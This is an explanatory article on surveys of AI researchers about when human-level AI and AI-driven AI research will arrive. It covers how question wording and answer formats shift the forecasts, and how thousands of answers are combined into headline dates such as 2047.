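# What surveys of AI researchers say about when artificial general intelligence will arrive and when AI will program AI

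## The surveys and the milestones they ask about

Since the early 1970s, researchers have polled people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about when machines will match human abilities. More recently they have also asked when AI will write the code and do the research that produces better AI. In the largest series of such surveys, respondents in 2022 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, and respondents in 2023 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. Later evidence is scattered across polls of different groups. Meanwhile, AI systems have reached many milestones earlier than respondents expected.

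In discussions of AI, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It can be given as a date or as the probability of reaching that level by each of several dates.

### How a survey differs from other forecasts

The organizers of a researcher survey send a questionnaire to people who work on AI, usually chosen because they have published at or attended a particular conference. Each person answers alone. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that runs the largest series, paid respondents $50 or the equivalent in 2023 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and the payment did not depend on their answers. The surveys show what people in the profession think. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.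 Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they ran their own, earlier survey to gauge perceptions and did not expect well-founded predictions.

Participants in a forecasting tournament put in far more work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, gathered 169 forecasters for a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, most of them not AI specialists. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the tournament had four stages and rewarded both accuracy and giving reasons that improved others' forecasts.

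In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool people's estimates without trading. In both cases, people can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, unlike respondents to a one-off survey. But somebody must eventually rule on whether the event happened, so the question needs concrete criteria. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND that language models largely drafted, argues that this narrows the target and probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticizes the Metaculus question on general AI as too strict, because it requires robotic skills, and also too loose,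 because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A model-based forecast is calculated from a set of inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, for instance, projects when the computing power available for AI will match a benchmark derived from estimates of the human brain's capacity. Choosing the inputs still takes judgment, but critics can dispute each one separately, which is hard to do when a survey response gives only a number.

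Statements by the heads of AI companies get the most attention, but they are the hardest to compare with other forecasts because they often lack probabilities or a clear definition. 80,000 Hours would not dismiss them, because company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. However, they have an incentive to sound optimistic because they need to raise money, and people who are already bullish about AI are more likely to end up running an AI company.

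### The main surveys

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in January 2024) lists 20 surveys. The oldest dates from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States about computers with intelligence "at adult human level".

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report the first of the modern surveys. They questioned 21 participants in a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, which drew people who wanted to build human-level AI directly. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the same survey, lists six doctoral students and a software patent attorney among the respondents. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in four groups and heard from 170,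 of whom 72 had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford that the two had organized or hosted.

AI Impacts and its academic partners surveyed a different population in 2016, inviting everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Most of these people worked on specific technical problems and had no professional stake in general AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey, for which the researchers drew on the same two conferences and also went back to the 2016 respondents, matching 49 of them individually across the two surveys. AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences for its 2022 survey, and researchers who had published at six venues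 for its 2023 survey.

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled 475 people in the field for a report published in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its panelists every month. Many LEAP questions are about outcomes that can be checked later, so the panel is partway between a survey and a forecasting tournament.

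| Survey | Year | Population | Respondents | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | Turing test, third-grade schoolwork, Nobel-quality science, superhuman intelligence |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Attendees of conferences on general AI and on the philosophy of AI; members of a Greek AI association; 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 | High-level machine intelligence (most professions) |
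| AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | High-level machine intelligence (every task), full automation of labor, 32 separate tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | Human-level machine intelligence (over 90% of economically relevant tasks) |
| AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | As in 2016 |
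| AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and in the journal JMLR | 2,778 | As in 2016, with 39 separate tasks |
| AAAI panel | 2025 | AI researchers and others in the field | 475 | General AI, without a date: whether scaling up current methods is likely to produce it |
| LEAP | 2025 onward | Computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists; superforecasters; the US public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030; specific outcomes in work, science and other areas |

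AI Impacts' own list gives smaller totals for its last two surveys, 461 and 1,714, because it counts only the people who answered the question on high-level machine intelligence. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so no single forecast is based on all 2,778 respondents.

### What counts as human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the broad sense, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. There is no agreement on a more exact definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and gave the model GPT-5 a score of 57%. Sarma and colleagues list several further definitions, some of which are based on AI's effects on the economy rather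 than its abilities.

Survey designers have mostly tried to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence." Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid associating their questionnaire with any camp, and defined it as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." They later regretted not explaining "most," which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

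AI Impacts kept the name and raised the bar. In its surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Almost every word adds a condition:

- *Unaided* rules out a system that reaches human performance only with a person helping it.
- *Every task* covers manual work along with office work. An AI that could do any job at a desk but could not wire a house would fall short.
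- *Better and more cheaply* makes cost part of the test, so a machine that outperformed surgeons at ten times their price would not count.

The questionnaire adds three instructions. Respondents should ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. They should "think feasibility, not adoption," so laws, habits and customers' preferences do not delay the date. And they should assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Every HLMI date is conditional on this last assumption, so a respondent who fears a war that halts research could answer 2047 but expect a later date.

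Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the weaker definitions in earlier surveys should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The same caution applies to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which also used the abbreviation HLMI but asked its new respondents about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Three different milestones share this abbreviation, and later authors mix them up. For example, Sarma and colleagues in one passage attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to answers from the 2023 survey.

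AI Impacts asked a separate, smaller set of respondents a parallel question about occupations. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and *full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when that is true of all occupations. The question includes the jury-member exception and the instruction to think about feasibility, but not the assumption of undisrupted science. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Under the wording respondents saw, labor could be fully automatable while every human worker was still in their job. Respondents have consistently put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two definitions look almost equivalent.

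For the narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, AI Impacts defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to.

### What a 50% date means

Some early polls asked simply when human-level AI would come. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, for example, 41% of voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. AI Impacts notes that such answers are ambiguous, because people might be giving their best guess or the year by which they would feel confident.

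Most organizers since 2009 have therefore asked for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents the same kind of question. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the other half gave their probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

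The 50% date is the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, according to one person's answer or a group's combined answers. The probability is cumulative, so "50% by 2047" includes the chance that HLMI comes in 2046, in 2035 or next year.

The 2023 survey's combined forecast spread the arrival of HLMI over a wide range of years, with a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. Between 2027 and 2047, the probability rises by an average of two percentage points a year. A headline saying that researchers expect human-level AI "in 2047" is therefore misleading, because they gave that particular year only about a 2% chance. For the same reason, the arrival of HLMI in 2035 would not by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

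The 50% date also doesn't show how unsure a respondent is. Two researchers could both answer 2047, but one might give a 10% chance by 2030 and the other a 10% chance by 2044. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to prepare now. Some people have no 50% date. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the 50% mark, and 28 did so for the 90% mark, meaning those 28 thought the probability that HLMI exists would never reach 90%.

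### Three meanings of "AI programs AI"

The phrase covers situations that researchers expect decades apart.

In the most modest form of AI programming AI, AI writes the code while a person decides what the program should do and judges whether it works. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked about an early version of this, writing readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list, from a specification and some examples. In 2023 it added a much larger task, building a website that can take payments, also from a set of specifications. Neither task is specific to AI, but people who develop AI systems spend much of their time on software, so AI that can write code speeds up their work.

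A more demanding milestone is for AI to carry out whole research tasks that a person assigns. The 2023 questionnaire included three such tasks, all to be done "without more input from humans": improving an existing language model by further training, replicating a published machine-learning study, and running a new study and writing it up well enough for a leading conference. For the new study, someone else chooses the research question and describes it in one sentence, and the system has to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results.

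The last milestone is AI replacing AI researchers. AI Impacts asks about this as the automation of an occupation, alongside truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and uses the same test, which is whether unaided machines can do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The job includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a line of research has failed. A system could take over most of a researcher's work and still fail the test, so this milestone is a poor marker for when AI begins to change the pace of research. 80,000 Hours likewise expects AI that meaningfully speeds up AI research to arrive before AI that can do the whole job.

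Companies rarely make clear which meaning they intend in their announcements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the system "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself." That description would fit either a tool that wrote code for OpenAI's engineers or one that ran experiments on its own.

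## How the wording of a question moves the forecast

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its timeline questions. The differences between their answers, some of which span decades, therefore come mostly from the questions and not from who answered them. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by asking about the same thing in a different way.

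### Tasks or occupations

The widest gap is between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event. Respondents asked about tasks gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2116. The FAOL date was more than 60 years later than the HLMI date in all three AI Impacts surveys.

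Grace and colleagues find this surprising, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or at about the same time.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the gap in the raw 2023 answers, so combining thousands of answers did not create it. Respondents asked to name a year gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years until a 50% chance of FAOL. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for HLMI within 40 years but only 10% for FAOL within 50.

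Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they list several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question included the clause about undisrupted science, so FAOL respondents may have been allowing for wars and collapses. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the main reason. If it were, the 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years would equal the chance of HLMI in an undisrupted world, which is at least 50%, multiplied by the chance of no disruption. The chance of no disruption would then be 20% or lower, so the typical respondent would have to think a disruption that blocks automation for half a century at least 80% likely. The calculation mixes medians from two groups, but it would have to be very far off for disruption to be the main reason. Adding the clause to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents would show how much of the gap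 it explains.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just given 2120 for that occupation can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. Respondents asked about HLMI did not answer these questions first, and "every task" may have made them think of typical tasks. A survey could test this by asking some people about FAOL before the occupation questions, and asking others to name the hardest task they can think of before they estimate a date for HLMI. If the HLMI date then moved decades later, the 2047 forecast would partly reflect respondents' failure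 to consider the hardest tasks.

The remaining possible explanations concern how people interpret the wording. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Others may take "automation" to mean that employers replace their staff, although the question includes an instruction to consider only feasibility. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated offer some evidence against the explanation based on physical work. Computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sports with 39. Respondents thinking mainly of physical work would presumably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing. However, they had just answered a question about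 AI researchers, which may have led them to think of their own field.

Adamczewski's analysis also shows that the probabilities for FAOL in the years 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. The clusters could mean that respondents understood the FAOL question in two different ways, or that they understood it the same way and disagreed about the answer. Asking respondents afterward what they had imagined would help distinguish these explanations.

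The earlier date is reported more often. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. He proposes treating the two questions as versions of one and pooling the answers, which, together with a change in how he averages them, yields an even chance by 2073. He argues that readers will remember a single headline number whatever the researchers do, so the number should at least draw on both questions. But if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Printing both dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, is clumsier but tells the reader more.

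### Years or probabilities

A question writer must also choose whether to fix the probability or the year. Half of AI Impacts' respondents give years for set probabilities (the *fixed-probabilities* format), and the other half give probabilities for set years (the *fixed-years* format). Each respondent keeps the same format throughout.

Either format can express the same opinion. In 2023, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Straight lines between those three points show roughly what probabilities someone with this view should give in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years group's median answers were much lower than those probabilities.

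| Years from 2023 | Probability of HLMI implied by the fixed-probabilities answers | Median answer of the fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

In the fixed-years group, the chance of HLMI reaches 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, compared with 5 and 20 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The groups' combined forecasts also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report an even chance after 17 years (2040) with fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) with fixed years. They give the two formats equal weight, so the published date of 2047 falls between these forecasts.

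The effect also appears for milestones that are much easier to picture than HLMI. Adamczewski found that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% chance in 2043 or later. The effect is not limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the group saw the same pattern among workers recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk while it was preparing its 2016 survey.

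Nobody has established why the two formats produce different forecasts. The years printed on the fixed-years form may anchor the answers. A person who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the sensible range and give them low, middling and high probabilities, whatever the milestone. The fixed-probabilities form lists no years. Doubt may also be easier to express on the fixed-years form. Someone who suspects that a milestone is centuries away can type 0% three times there, but has to write "never" or invent an enormous number when the form asks for years.

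A survey could test for anchoring by offering 5, 10 and 20 years to some respondents and 20, 50 and 100 to others. AI Impacts' HLMI question offers 40 years where its other questions offer 50, a mistake from an earlier survey that the group kept so that results would stay comparable. This difference doesn't test for anchoring, because everyone who got HLMI in that format saw 40 years.

It is also unknown which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the dates from a survey that uses only one format have an error of unknown size. When two surveys use different formats, readers can mistake the effect of the format for a change in researchers' opinions.

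### Asking about progress so far

Survey designers can also derive a date without asking respondents for one. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how many years, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then projected each answer forward, assuming a constant pace. For example, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years.

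The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The method has some appeal because it relies on what researchers have seen first-hand and calculates the forecast from that.

The 19-year estimate could be too long as well as too short. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, 19 years is too long. It may also be too long because the paper's formula divides the years worked by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the total time counted from the day the respondent started. If the 19 years are that total, some of them have already passed.

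On the other hand, HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest essential area, and half of the projections are later than the median. "Human-level ability" in one area is also an easier target than doing the work better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues add that some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and others are abilities, such as speech recognition. One very successful method could bring about HLMI while the other areas were still far from human level, so HLMI doesn't correspond to any particular share of areas. The closeness of 19 and 24 is weak evidence for the earlier date, but it could easily come from two errors canceling out.

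### Predicting what a panel will say

Some questions describe a whole future instead of a single milestone. In its first survey, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, presented scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and can book a family vacation as well as a good travel agent, while household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human help.

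The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress." Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts' answers were predicted shares of votes, not probabilities.

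A candidate's expected share of the vote can be very different from the candidate's chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning, according to *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on a statistics blog. Bouchard gives a more extreme example. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree by then, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and a person who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%.

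The future state of AI will be harder to agree on than an eruption, so a panelist has to allow for voters who judge it differently. Let *p* be the panelist's probability that progress really is rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would then choose "rapid," and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The share to expect is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

A panelist who trusts the panel's judgment might set *a* at 90% and *b* at 5%, in which case an answer of 23% means *p* is about 21%. A panelist who trusts it less might set *a* at 70% and *b* at 20%, and the same answer then means *p* is only 6%. The published average could come from either belief, or from people who misread a long question and gave their own probability of rapid progress.

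Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a question about the scenarios themselves has no agreed answer. The result of a panel vote will be known, so the institute can reward panelists who predict it well. The approach also relies on a crowd judging better than most of its members. These are good reasons to include such a question, but the answers are still not probabilities.

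The institute accepted the point about reporting. By early December 2025 it had reworded the report to state that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change in its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The new wording is accurate, but few readers wanted to know how experts expect the panel to vote. LEAP could ask panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for their prediction of the vote.

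Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, so respondents who expected AI to stall could only choose "slow." Seeing three ambitious scenarios may also have led people to treat the least ambitious as a minimum. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. People evidently agree little about where the scale begins. Bouchard is right that a single version of the question cannot show whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers. Finding out would require a second version that includes a scenario of almost no progress.

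### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

Some researchers would drop forecasting questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue that such questions treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, the resulting numbers hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They also object that whoever writes the questions decides what matters, since a respondent who must put a probability on human extinction cannot say that some other danger seems more pressing.

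Their own survey, in the summer of 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and the effect on jobs with 7%. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things, priorities and probabilities. A person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now.

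The criticism that numbers hide disagreement applies mainly to how people report them. When AI Impacts asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, about 15% of respondents said 4% or less, and about 15% said 75% or more, according to Adamczewski's tables. The answers show the disagreement in detail, and it is lost only when someone reduces them to a single year, 2047.

Questions that don't ask for numbers can obscure respondents' views just as much. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. They acknowledge that they deliberately left AGI undefined, and the statement contains no date. Someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who expects it in three hundred could both agree, and no future event could show that either was wrong to do so. The strongest argument for asking for numbers is that a forecaster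 who gives high probabilities to things that do not happen will eventually look bad.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, argues in its *FAQ* on survey methods that governments already rely on some guess about a technology's future when they regulate it or decide not to. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She sees little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly reliable and would treat them as rough estimates.

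A 2023 finding by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute shows how rough forecasts about AI can be. They asked college graduates how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X." Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

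Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme case of the instability that makes them cautious about their own results. In the FAQ, however, AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote "5%" when they meant a minuscule probability. Someone rounding one in a million to a whole percentage would write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and so had more practice with such questions, gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. Even if the effect is common, it is not obvious that thinking about lightning improves people's answers.

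People have everyday experience with even chances but very little with small ones, so the wording of a timeline question may affect a survey's 10% date more than its 50% date. The 10% date is often the one that matters for preparing in time. Nobody has tested for this difference by showing example odds to half the respondents in a timeline survey.

### What a careful question contains

A careful survey writer describes the milestone concretely enough that an optimist and a skeptic would agree on whether it had happened. The description specifies whether the machine must be doing the work or only be able to do it, whether physical work counts, and what the cost may be. If respondents are asked to assume that science continues undisturbed, the writer includes that assumption in every version of the question. The writer asks for respondents' own probabilities, and asks separately for any predictions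 about other people's opinions. The possible answers include "never" and, if there are scenarios, one in which very little changes.

The writer of a survey question cannot know how people will read it. AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud what they took each question to mean as they worked through its questionnaire. This method catches misunderstandings but does not measure how much they change the answers. To measure that, the organizers need to assign respondents at random to at least two versions of a question and publish the results for each version separately. Murphy says that LEAP now includes experiments of this kind.

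Rewording a question to improve it makes the answers harder to compare with earlier surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that much of the data Zhang and colleagues gathered in 2019 is not directly comparable with the 2016 results because the wording changed. AI Impacts has instead kept its old wording, even for its mistaken 40-year question. Organizers with a few thousand respondents can use both versions by giving the old wording to a random half and the new wording to the other half. Answers to the old wording continue the series, and the difference between the halves measures the effect of the new wording.

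## How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts got the date 2047 from its 2023 survey by turning each of 1,714 responses about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into a probability curve, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The averaged curve is called an *aggregate forecast*. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate," but a median is the middle answer, which could be a different year.

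### From three answers to a curve

Whichever answer format they see, each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year, such as a 50% chance within 20 years.

Grace and colleagues first removed answers they could not use. The 2023 survey produced 17,793 sets of answers across all the milestones. In 555 of them, the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date fell for later dates, which is impossible. Another 568 were incomplete. The researchers also dropped 117 sets in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably divided 100% among three periods. These removals, together with answers that lacked a usable number, came to about 8% of the total.

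Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, and the other half gave years for set probabilities, such as 50%, so the remaining answers cannot simply be averaged. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a complete curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called the *gamma distribution*.

Statisticians often use the gamma distribution to describe waiting times. Suppose that HLMI requires several breakthroughs, one after another, and that each comes at random at the same average rate. The total wait then follows a gamma distribution. Two numbers determine the curve. The shape, *k*, corresponds to the number of breakthroughs, although it need not be a whole number. The scale, *θ*, is the average wait for each one. The relative likelihood that the wait ends at time *t* is proportional to

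*t*^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*).

Adding this up from zero to *t*, and scaling the total to 100%, gives *F*(*t*), the probability that HLMI has arrived by time *t*. The curve starts at zero in the survey year and approaches 100% without reaching it.

For each respondent, a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If the person gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the computer minimizes

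(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

Respondents never see the curve fitted to their answers. Adamczewski notes that AI Impacts' papers do not justify the choice of the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions. The gamma at least suits the question, because it cannot place HLMI in the past and it allows for a very long wait.

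### Averaging the curves

With a curve for every respondent, the next step is simple. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the probabilities. If there are *n* respondents, the averaged curve is

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*,

and the headline date is the year in which *F̄* reaches 50%.

An example with three invented respondents shows what averaging does. Give each of them a gamma curve with a shape of 1. This special case is the exponential distribution, in which the chance that HLMI arrives in the coming year, if it has not arrived already, never changes. For a person whose 50% point is *m* years away,

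*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

Suppose three people's 50% points are 10, 25 and 100 years. After 25 years, the first person's probability is 82%, the second's is 50% and the third's is 16%, so the average is 49%. The table shows when the averaged curve reaches three probability levels, along with the results of two other ways of combining the same opinions.

| Method | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
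|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three curves | 3.1 | 25.6 | 177 |
| Median (the middle respondent) | 3.8 | 25 | 83 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3 | 25.7 | 74 |

All three methods agree on the 50% date, but the average's 90% date is more than twice as far away as the middle respondent's. The average reaches 90% at year 177, when the first two people are more than 99% sure that HLMI has arrived but the third still sees a 29% chance that it has not. Averaged over the three people, that 29% accounts for nearly all of the remaining 10% doubt and gives the curve a long tail. Similarly, about two-thirds of the average's 10% probability at year 3 comes from the first person's forecast.

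The real survey's curve also has a long tail. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, or 2073, but the published curve does not reach 90% until 2186. Some of that difference arises because the curve also includes the other half of the respondents, whose question format produced later forecasts.

Averaging the answers gives a 50% date only a few years earlier than the median respondent's. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% after 17. In the fixed-years group, the figures are 40 years and 34. The averaged dates are earlier because, at each group's median date, respondents who put the chance above 50% were on average further from 50% than those who put it below.

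### What the other methods assume

Averaging probabilities makes sense for a reader who believes that one respondent is right but has no idea which. Every opinion, including the extreme ones, should then count equally in the final probability.

Using a median means treating the middle opinion as the best guide, however far away the others are. A skeptic who says 200 years has the same influence as one who says 2 million. Müller and Bostrom reported medians, with a 50% chance of their version of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports medians for its expert panel, LEAP, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which gives the forecasts of "the median expert." Part of the 111-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's 90% date and AI Impacts' may therefore come from how each survey combined its answers, although the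 two surveys also defined HLMI differently.

Adamczewski chose the median curve, which takes the middle probability in each year, because its 50% point is the same as the median of people's 50% dates. In his comparison of the two methods on the 2023 data, as in the table, the median curve starts below the average and later rises above it, so the forecast looks more confident.

The *geometric mean of odds* gives more weight to extreme opinions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To combine *n* forecasts, an analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair, but the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while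 the geometric mean falls from about 3.2% to about 1.0%.

This is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure. But many people in the AI Impacts data answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined odds zero, whatever everyone else said. An analyst can avoid this by capping the answers, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends largely on the cap. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary average when he caps all answers at about 10% and 90%. Ordinary averaging therefore treats extreme answers much as if nobody could be more than 90% sure. He considers this odd, because the survey asks half its respondents specifically about probabilities of 10% and 90%.

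While updating a review of timelines for the research group Epoch, Atkinson fit gamma curves to a different set of AGI forecasts and combined the curves using the geometric mean. The results were "pretty similar" to the original summary, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2043.

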